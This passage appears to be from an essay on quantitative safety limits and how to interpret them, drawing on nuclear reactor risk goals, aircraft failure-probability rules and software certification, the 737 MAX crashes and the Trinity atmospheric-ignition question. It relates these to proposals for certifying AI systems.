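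The study correctly found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had worried about most. The Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. An event tree can show engineers where a plant is weak even when its estimate of the total risk shouldn't be trusted.

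### The 1986 safety goals

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island led the NRC to write down how safe reactors should be. Its 1986 statement influenced many regulatory decisions, although it was not a regulation (Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*). The statement's general aim was that people living near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health".

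Two numerical objectives made this more precise. For "an average individual in the vicinity of a nuclear power plant", the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from "other accidents to which members of the U.S. population are generally exposed". For people near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk "resulting from all other causes".

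As Gordon and colleagues report, regulators generally translate these goals into 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death within a mile of the site boundary, and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer within ten miles. The first figure is based on an assumed rate of about 5 deaths per 10,000 Americans each year from accidents of all kinds, and the second on about 2 per 1,000 from cancer. Both baselines are actual frequencies, so the goals, taken literally, would become stricter if roads became safer, even with no change to the reactors.

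The NRC also proposed a guideline that the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material should be less than one in a million per year of reactor operation, the same limit as in the grid certificate.

To compare a plant with the health objectives, analysts have to model the wind, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, as well as the reactor. They usually stop before modeling what happens outside the plant. NRC staff describe core damage frequency as the usual substitute for cancer risk, and the frequency of a large early release as the substitute for prompt deaths. The usual American benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a hundred to a thousand times as high as the meltdown figures in reports of Russell's views. At that frequency, a plant would reach the limit set by the cancer objective only if each core damage accident gave the average person within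 ten miles a one-in-50 chance of fatal cancer.

In 1990, the NRC chose three goals for new designs: core damage below one in 10,000 per year, a large release below one in a million per year, and a probability below one in ten that the containment building fails in a severe accident. A design exactly at the first and third limits would suffer core damage with a failed containment once in 100,000 years. If more than a tenth of those failures led to a large release, the design would exceed the second limit.

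### A credence about a rate

Under the 1986 statement, staff were to compare *mean* estimates with the health objectives. A plant has only one core damage frequency, if it has one at all, so the mean is an average over the values that frequency might have, weighted by the analyst's confidence in each. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick had explained the idea in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 1981. They used *frequency* for the rate at which an accident would occur if the situation were repeated many times, and *probability* for a person's degree of confidence about that rate. In the terms used here, an analyst spreads a credence over several possible values of a chance. Kaplan and Garrick called the result a "probability of frequency".

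Suppose an analyst considers three values possible for a new type of reactor:

| Core damage per reactor-year | Credence before operation | Contribution to the mean | Credence after 1,000 clean reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 6 in a million | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 30 in a million | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100 in a million | 4% |

The most likely value, one in 100,000, is a tenth of the American benchmark. But the mean is 136 in a million, or about one in 7,400, so the reactor fails to meet the benchmark on that measure. Nearly three quarters of the mean comes from the worst value, in which the analyst has little confidence.

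After 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, the mean falls to 77 in a million and the reactor meets the benchmark. Only the analyst's credences need have changed, since the reactor's actual rate may have been the same throughout. The credences shifted because such a record would have had a probability of only 37 per cent at the worst value.

The mean is the right figure for a bet on one reactor in one year. Over a longer period it overstates the chance of at least one accident, as it did with the possible software flaw on the grid. Multiplying 136 in a million by 1,000 reactor-years and converting to a probability gives 12.7 per cent. Calculating that chance for each possible rate and then averaging the results gives 9.8 per cent. A regulator with hundreds of identical reactors therefore needs the whole set of credences.

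In the United States, NRC staff nevertheless compare means with the limits. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC Regulatory Guide 1.174) covers changes to licensed plants. Under the guide, staff use the mean that results when analysts carry the uncertainty in the inputs through the whole calculation. They treat an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small. But according to Gordon and colleagues, Hungary allows no change that raises a plant's risk at all.

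The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990), which covered five American plants, shows where some of these credences come from. When neither data nor computer models could settle a question, such as how a containment building would respond to a given pressure, the staff convened panels of experts and trained them in stating probabilities. Each expert gave a credence for each of a range of values, and the analysts averaged the answers with equal weights, so the resulting credence may not be one that any single expert held.

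For accidents that started inside the Surry plant in Virginia, the study gave a median core damage frequency of 23 in a million per year and a mean of 40 in a million, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 130 in a million. The spread was much wider for earthquakes. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the mean was 77 in a million with one set of expert judgements about earthquakes in the region and 3 in a million with another. With the more pessimistic set, the mean was more than 17 times the median and depended almost entirely on how much credence the experts gave to severe and very rare earthquakes, about which they had the least evidence.

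### Is the rate itself a belief?

Kaplan and Garrick used two concepts, an unknown rate in the world and a degree of belief about that rate. George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in *Science* in 1990 that safety assessments need only one concept of probability, and that all the probabilities in them are degrees of belief.

The argument starts with the analysts' model of the world, which may, for instance, treat accidents as random events with a constant rate. Analysts are unsure of both the rate and the model's assumptions, and serious accidents are too rare to settle either, so they have to combine operating records with expert opinion. They can do this with Bayes's rule, but only if the experts' opinions count as probabilities. On this view, even the probabilities inside the model are beliefs, namely those an analyst would hold if the model and its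 rate were correct. Apostolakis still separated uncertainty within the model from uncertainty about it, to help analysts keep track of them, but did not think they involved two kinds of probability.

An earlier theorem of de Finetti's supports this position. Suppose an analyst considers a long series of good and bad reactor-years equally probable in any order. De Finetti proved that this analyst's beliefs have exactly the same form as those of someone who assumes a constant rate and spreads credence over its possible values. The analyst can therefore calculate with a rate without believing that the reactor has one.

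Statisticians who favour the frequency view object that this treats well-tested and untested numbers alike. If a diesel has failed 30 times in 1,000 tests, someone who puts its failure probability at one in 1,000 is wrong about the diesel. No comparable test exists for a core damage frequency of one in 100,000. If a plant runs for 40 years without core damage, the data alone show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below 3/40, or 7.5 per cent per year, which is 750 times the American benchmark. A frequentist would say that any lower figure depends on the event tree and expert judgement, and that a licence should make this clear.

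Frequentist critics also worry that a company could choose experts who favour its design. A regulator who treats probabilities only as beliefs has no obvious ground for rejecting an estimate that suits the company. Standard priors for reactor failure data can limit the company's room to choose but do not remove it. Apostolakis's defenders can answer that frequentists also use judgement, since they have to decide which plants to count together and which failures to treat as independent.

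Apostolakis's view that probability is a degree of belief fits a plant's core damage frequency better than the component failure rates used to calculate it. Repeated tests can measure the failure rate of a common type of diesel generator, so calling that rate a belief adds little. The core damage frequency of a particular plant also depends on assumptions about shared failures, missing scenarios and rare earthquakes that no test has settled, so accepting the result requires believing those assumptions.

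The dispute came up again when the NRC was drafting its latest reactor rules. One commenter objected to the term "risk performance", arguing that performance can be measured whereas risk is calculated. The NRC kept the term and replied that a performance measure can be either measurable or calculable.

### Counting the melted cores

A frequentist can at least check the computed figures against the record of the whole industry. By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for somewhat more than 20,000 reactor-years. The usual list of core melts contains five cores in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The table uses 20,000 reactor-years and assumes that melts occur independently.

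| Fukushima counts as | Melts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Same, if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one event | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% | 32% |
| three events | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% | 5% |

If Fukushima counts as one event, the record is somewhat worse than Rasmussen's figure would suggest and quite compatible with the American benchmark. If it counts as three, Rasmussen's figure looks untenable. But the percentages in the second row are not valid evidence, because one tsunami caused all three melts, so they were not independent. Counting Fukushima as one event is therefore better for testing a computed frequency. The full count of five melted cores is correct for estimating how many cores will melt, though they may melt in groups.

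A plant's core damage frequency usually describes a single reactor, so it gives little information about the combined risk from several reactors on one site. Gordon and colleagues list that risk among the problems regulators are still working on. According to their survey, Britain calculates the risk of death for a whole site, while South Korea calculates it for each reactor.

The result also depends on what counts as a melt. Two French reactors at Saint-Laurent melted a small part of their fuel, one in 1969 and one in 1980, and most lists leave them out. Minh Ha-Duong and Venance Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, found no complete and authoritative public record of nuclear accidents, so they compiled one from published sources. They used the seven-level international scale, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents at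 level 7. In five years picked at random from the historical record, the chance of finding at least one accident was 14 per cent for level 7 and 67 per cent for level 4 or above. They warned that the definition of an accident is fuzzy.

The 14 per cent figure corresponds to about 3 per cent per calendar year. Because this rate is per year rather than per reactor, it gives a year in the 1950s, when few reactors existed, the same weight as a recent one. It may therefore be too low as a forecast for today's roughly 440 reactors if the risk per reactor has stayed the same.

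Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, the rate that four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years would give. They concluded that the world could expect more than one such accident in the next decade. They also checked whether the industry had learned from earlier accidents and found little or no improvement, depending on which list of accidents they used. Since their record ended, reactors have run for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, there would be no core melt in a period that long about a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence against their estimate.

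Forecasts depend heavily on the rate used. For 440 reactors, Rose and Sweeting's rate gives 1.2 expected accidents per decade, while a rate of three in 20,000 reactor-years gives about 0.7. A rate of one in 100,000, a common target for new plants, gives 0.04.

Defenders of the computed figures reply that old and new reactors do not belong in one reference class. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and it had no Western-style containment building. Operators elsewhere changed their training after Three Mile Island and added backup power after Fukushima. In their view, a seventy-year average describes a mixture of plants, many of which have closed.

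The argument has some force, but it is easy to misuse. If analysts exclude Chernobyl for its design, Three Mile Island for its training and Fukushima for its sea wall, they will always be left with a class that has had no accidents. They should define the class by features they could have listed beforehand, and apply the same definition to the accident-free years. For example, light-water reactors, the most common type, account for roughly three quarters of all reactor-years. Counting only these reactors removes Chernobyl but also about 5,000 reactor-years. That leaves two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 7,500, which is only slightly lower than the rate for all reactors.

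The newest designs may be much safer. Westinghouse, for instance, calculated a core damage frequency of about 5 in 10 million per year for its AP1000. Reactors of this type have run for fewer than 100 reactor-years. Even if they melted as often as the historical average, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time would be more than 98 per cent. The operating record is therefore too short to confirm or refute the claim that new reactors are safer, so the claim depends on the calculation.

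### Present rules

Regulators have not agreed on a limit. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, the criteria for core damage range from one in 10,000 per reactor-year in Japan and the United States to one in a million in the Netherlands. Belgium, Germany and Spain have no numerical criteria, and in Sweden the operators choose their own. Some of the figures also differ in what they cover. France's limit of one in 100,000 for new plants covers internal failures and natural hazards, while its objective of one in a million excludes natural hazards.

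The Netherlands also has a societal risk curve of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues want for AI. It limits accidents that kill n people off-site, where n is more than ten, to a frequency of one in 1,000 per year divided by n². The limit is one in 10 million per year for 100 deaths and one in a billion per year for 1,000 deaths.

The United States has moved away from fixed numbers in its newest reactor rule. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional way to license new reactors. Its *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* sets no numerical limit, but requires applicants to measure the overall risk and meet objectives that the NRC accepts and that "provide an appropriate level of safety". Applicants may use the 1986 health objectives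 or propose something else.

One reason is that the old measures do not suit every design. The NRC notes that core damage may have no clear meaning in a molten-salt reactor, whose fuel can be liquid from the start. Under the rule's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements*, an applicant can use either a probabilistic calculation or another systematic evaluation of risk, and must update whichever it chooses at least every five years.

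Some commenters asked for a number, and others feared that each company would have to invent its own measure and persuade the NRC to accept it. After the rule came out, the Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticised it for never defining "safe enough". The NRC had answered that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough, and that a plant must also satisfy rules on design, backup systems and operation. In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, on approaches its staff would accept.

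Britain has kept its numbers but uses them as targets. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, gives each target two values. New facilities should at least meet the *basic safety level*, and inspectors do not usually press for more once a plant reaches the much stricter *basic safety objective*. For the yearly risk of death to a person off-site, Gordon and colleagues list a level of one in 10,000 and an objective of one in a million, the same figures that HSE chose in 1988. For an accident that kills 100 people, the level is one in 100,000 per year and the objective is one in 10 million. Their survey lists no British target for core damage.

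Another British target limits radiation dose based on how often a fault is likely to start. According to ONR, a fault expected more than once in 1,000 years should give nobody off-site a dose above 1 millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. For faults expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, the level is 10 millisieverts. An engineer who computes too low a frequency can therefore design for too large a dose.

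In 2026, ONR published a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* for consultation. ONR describes most of the principles as guidance for inspectors, not law, and asks inspectors to look for an overall balance of safety instead of applying each one rigidly. Inspectors may concentrate on the hazard itself if an accident could do great harm or if knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

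## Aircraft: catastrophic failures per flight-hour

Aviation regulators also compare a calculated accident frequency with a limit, but they can check it against much more experience, because thousands of similar airliners fly for decades. Their strictest limit covers *catastrophic failure conditions*, which are failures of an aircraft's systems that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls. Each such condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour.

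### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit grew out of the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current guidance for manufacturers, British officials assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to the design of aircraft systems. For Concorde to do no worse, all its systems together could cause at most one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.

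To check that total, engineers would have had to analyse every system on the aircraft and add up the results. The officials considered this impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives the same derivation in its equivalent guidance, in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and says the figure of 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The other two numbers are rough frequencies from accident records. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the officials intended.

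Manufacturers usually reach one in a billion by multiplying larger probabilities, as reactor engineers do. Suppose a backup valve can fail without anyone noticing, and regular inspections keep the probability that it has already failed at one in 1,000. If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses both once in a billion hours.

The FAA counts the loss of both valves as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that the valves fail independently, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

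### A limit for a whole fleet

American regulations state the limit in words, and the figure of one in a billion appears only in the guidance. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which means "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of one type.

This definition applies to a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. At one in a billion per hour, one failure condition is expected to occur 0.09 times in those hours. The table shows the result for different fleets, assuming every condition is exactly at the limit.

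| Aircraft | Expected occurrences of one condition | Chance of at least one | Expected accidents from 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 8.6% | 9 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 36% | 45 |

For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, an engineer can reasonably say that no single condition is expected to occur, but should still expect nine accidents from the 100 conditions together. For 5,000 aircraft, even the statement about a single condition becomes doubtful, although the hourly probability is the same. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit, which would raise the expected number of accidents from one condition in the 5,000-aircraft fleet to 1.35.

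The FAA defines the average probability per flight-hour as the predicted number of occurrences in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight-hours. Unlike the grid certificate, this definition specifies a reference class. Even a fleet's record, like the grid controller's five years, is too short for the limit to be an actual frequency, though the definition resembles one. A single accident in 90 million flight-hours gives a frequency 11 times the limit. The limit corresponds to 0.09 accidents in those hours, which can only be a predicted number, so the limit has to concern a chance or a credence.

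Stating a limit per hour also makes it look stricter than stating it per year. For a machine that runs continuously, one in a billion per hour is about 9 in a million per year. If the grid controller had a single catastrophic failure condition at the aviation limit, its yearly probability of catastrophic failure would be almost nine times its certified limit of one in a million.

### Why software has no failure probability

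Engineers can count how often valves wear out. Any fault in software is there from the start, since software does not wear out. Software still fails at unpredictable times, because the inputs that trigger the fault arrive unpredictably. A failure rate for software therefore makes sense, but a rate this low is difficult to measure.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, or more than 11 years at the FAA's limit, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the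 rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the limit, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is 33 times the total flying time of the 1,000 aircraft above.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate how a program's reliability improves as programmers find and fix its faults. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers had removed one fault, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they had removed six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

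Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves reliability more slowly over time. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and removing each of them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out would take another long period of use.

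Aviation authorities therefore regulate how companies develop software. In the FAA's terms, a programmer's mistake is an *error*, which can cause a failure but does not count as one. Because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a planned set of checks meant to find and correct such errors. The main industry standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm, with 26 for minor failures and 71 for catastrophic ones. The 71 include showing that each condition in a program's decision can by itself change the outcome of that decision.

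Meeting all 71 objectives does not produce a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers judged that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*).

The safety calculation thus leaves out software faults, which gives the same total as assuming there are none. A calculated figure of one in a billion is the probability of a catastrophic hardware failure if the software works as intended. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical limits that apply to everything else, but also concluded that nobody could yet show that complex software met them. The authorities' practice is easier to defend than inventing a number, provided nobody mistakes the calculated figure for the probability that the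 whole aircraft fails.

### A credence that the program is perfect

In 2012 Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed asking instead whether a program is *perfect*, meaning that it would never fail, however long it ran. Checking the design and proving properties of the code provide more direct evidence of perfection than of any particular failure rate. An assessor can therefore state a credence that the program is perfect.

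If q is that credence and s is the chance that an imperfect program survives a given period, then the probability of no failure is

q + (1 − q) × s.

For longer periods s falls towards zero, but the total never falls below q. An assessor who is 91.4 per cent sure that a program is perfect can give it at most an 8.6 per cent chance of failing during the fleet's 90 million hours, which is the same chance as the one-in-a-billion limit allows. Evidence that would justify a credence of 91.4 per cent is much easier to imagine than three billion hours of testing.

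A constant rate spreads the risk over 30 years, but an imperfect program might fail in its first week. Test flights and early service provide some evidence against faults that cause early failures. The assessor also has to justify the figure of 91.4 per cent. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) has since reported that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements.

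But a clean accident record does not show that the programs were perfect. In 2015 the FAA warned that the Boeing 787's generator control units would all shut down at once after running continuously for 248 days, because a software counter that ticked 100 times a second overflowed at that point. Boeing found the fault in a laboratory before it caused an accident, and airlines avoided it by switching the power off and on again.

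Littlewood and Rushby's main result concerns a complex program backed up by a simpler one that may be perfect. Suppose the complex program fails once in 10,000 demands, and the simple one has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million. Multiplying the two numbers is valid because whether the simple program is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. It would be unsafe to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs, because the same difficult input may make both fail. The assessor still has to consider whether the evidence for the two numbers could be wrong for the same reason.

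Bloomfield and Rushby likewise ask assessors to judge a system's failure rate and say how confident they are in that rate. As with the reactor that had three possible rates, a small doubt about the rate can account for most of the risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software that meets its specification perfectly can still cause a crash if the specification is wrong. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight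 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as *major* in normal flight, which allows about one failure in 100,000 flight-hours, and as *hazardous* in an extreme manoeuvre, which allows about one in 10 million. Both categories permit a design in which a single failure causes the activation. If Boeing had classified the activation as *catastrophic*, relying on one sensor would have broken the rules whatever the sensor's failure rate.

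The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA says in its current guidance that nobody can yet usefully calculate the probability of crew errors, so analysts may assume that pilots will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the task is not too demanding. In the Lion Air cockpit, the false reading also set off other warnings, and MCAS activated again each time the pilots countered it.

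After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that would be one crash per 29 million hours, about 35 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The MAX fleet was then flying very roughly 100,000 hours a month, so at the estimated crash rate the chance of another crash by mid-March was about 1 per cent. The Ethiopian crash was strong evidence that even this estimate was too low.

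When regulators grounded the MAX, it had made about half a million flights. At two and a half hours each, those flights total 1.25 million hours, so the two MCAS crashes amount to one per 625,000 hours. If the true rate had been one in a billion per hour, the chance of two or more such crashes would have been less than one in a million. "Extremely improbable" was therefore false as a claim about the frequency of this failure.

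But Boeing had not made that claim about MCAS. MCAS malfunctioned on three flights: the two that crashed and one the day before the Lion Air crash, when the crew landed the same aircraft safely. Three malfunctions in 1.25 million hours is about one per 400,000 hours, well within the limit for a major failure. The crashes showed that the malfunction was in the wrong category, but they gave no reason to think it happened more often than that category allowed.

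Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents of modern aircraft to mistakes in deciding what the safety requirements should be, and call the MCAS crashes a typical but egregious example. A certificate that depends on a world model can miss such mistakes. They find that the scheme proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in established safety engineering. The missing steps include finding the hazards and checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them. A verifier could have proved that MCAS moved the stabiliser exactly as specified, but it would have needed a world model that included faulty sensors and confused pilots to detect the danger.

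Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rose too high. These changes did not depend on a better probability estimate either. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

### Why airliners are reliable

The FAA credits the safety of aircraft systems to fail-safe design, combined with engineering judgment and calculation. It says it has kept the Concorde figures because the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable". On this account, the method makes aircraft safe, and the accident record confirms this.

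John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, reverses this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that no test or calculation can establish reliability as high as an airliner's, because engineers must always judge how well a test represents real flying. When they fire dead birds into an engine, for example, they have to decide how many birds to use, how heavy they should be and how fast to fire them. A small misjudgment matters little for an ordinary machine, but the error it introduces can be far larger than a claimed failure probability of one in a billion.

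Yet airliners are very reliable. Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly and draw on the millions of hours flown by earlier versions and on investigations of many past crashes. Engineers learn mainly from this experience that a familiar design works, but the formal assessment makes their knowledge look as if it came from calculation.

The accident record fits Downer's view in one respect. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year and their systems only just met the original limit, those systems would cause seven or eight severe accidents a year. The real number is much lower, so meeting the limit can't by itself explain how safe airliners are. The FAA also says its figures are not accident-rate goals.

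Concorde offers a rough test, since it was a radically new design and only 14 entered airline service. It had one fatal crash, in 2000, in roughly a quarter of a million flight-hours, or about four per million hours, compared with the one per million that the British officials had started from. But even at one per million, the chance of at least one crash in that many hours would have been about 22 per cent, so this is weak evidence that novelty made Concorde more dangerous.

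The 737 MAX supports both accounts. It came from a family of aircraft with half a century of service, but that record contained no evidence about MCAS, which was new to the 737. The FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the design if Boeing had classified the failure correctly. Because long service reveals failures that careful analysis missed, Downer gives the better explanation of why anyone should believe a figure as low as one in a billion. A regulator could not have the same confidence in a new kind of grid controller, which would have neither a long record nor thousands of similar predecessors.

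### Certifying machine learning

Machine learning makes development assurance harder to apply. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code to requirements. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data, and engineers can't trace any one of its millions of parameters to a requirement.

In guidance published in 2024, EASA proposed *learning assurance*, which adds checks on the training data, the training process and the network's performance on new data. It did not expect to accept machine learning yet at the two highest levels of software assurance, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, open for comment until February 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist or work with people, but not more autonomous ones.

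The FAA published an AI roadmap in July 2024. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses, and it distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been developing a joint process for certifying machine learning. By early 2026, neither the FAA nor its European counterpart, EASA, had a general way to approve a learned component whose failure alone could destroy an airliner.

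Unlike other software, a neural network might be given its own failure probability. A 2020 study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined how to include the error rate on new images of a network that finds runways in camera images in the ordinary safety assessment. This works for modest error rates. But a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If any misread image could cause a crash, the network could misread only about 3 in 100 trillion and still meet the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A test on a million independent images without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below 3 in a million, a bound about 100 million times too high.

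One misread image would not normally bring down an aircraft, since a well-designed system compares successive images with each other and with readings from other instruments. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also adding a *guard*, a simpler program that checks the learned component while it runs and can be assured by conventional methods. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation can then combine the network's measured error rate with a credence that the guard is perfect. This approach works only if the guard can recognise a dangerous output, which is difficult when the network's task is to detect something that no simpler program can.

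## The Trinity test and the single release of an AI system

Aviation regulators can check their limit against a long accident record. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, had no such record when they exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some of them had worried that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion would set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. They could not settle this by experiment, because if the atmosphere had ignited, everyone would have died.

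### What the physicists calculated

In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, raised the danger that an atomic bomb could ignite the air. Hans Bethe and others soon calculated that it could not. The best-known calculation is a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dated August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the rate at which fusing nuclei add energy to the hot air with the rate at which its electrons radiate energy away. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss.

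Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains from fusion at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have had to burn roughly 1,500 tonnes of material and pass all the energy to the air, but the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

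They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats this as a doubt that the project overrode when it went ahead with Trinity, although the report was written after the test. The doubts at the time of the test may have been greater. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

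The famous figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, the wartime head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the article. Compton told Buck that he would not have proceeded if the chances of vaporising the earth were more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

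Compton's limit was therefore three in a million, and the calculated risk was just below it. Later accounts have garbled this. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, in an addendum to an interview with Bethe, gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of Compton's limit. The method of the 1946 report could not have produced either figure, because it gives a ratio of losses to gains, not a probability.

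AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* infers that Compton probably accepted such a risk, since he lived for three years after Buck's account and never disputed it. His silence is weak evidence, but no other record of a limit seems to exist. For the 2.3 billion people then alive, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### A probability for something impossible

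In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Government officials asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to look at the question again, and its director reported the result in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The laboratory's physicists simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than 10,000 times the size of Trinity, and assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than measurements allowed. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy.

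If the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, three in a million was wrong both as a hypothetical frequency and as a propensity. Someone who repeated the test a billion times would never see the atmosphere catch fire, so the frequency is zero. The propensity is also zero, because the bomb and the air had no tendency to start such a fire.

The figure could still have been reasonable as a credence. James Conant, a senior official who watched the test, expected a quick flash. When the light seemed to last for seconds, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. His credence must have risen sharply and then fallen, while the chance stayed at zero. Bethe told Horgan that the thought never occurred to him.

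A physicist who trusted the calculation completely would have put the risk at zero. Any larger credence has to come from the possibility that the calculation was flawed:

P(ignition) = P(flaw) × P(ignition, given a flaw).

Three in a million could be a 3-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the calculation times a 1-in-1,000 chance that the atmosphere would then burn. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that for very small risks of disaster, the chance of such a flaw often matters more than anything in the calculation.

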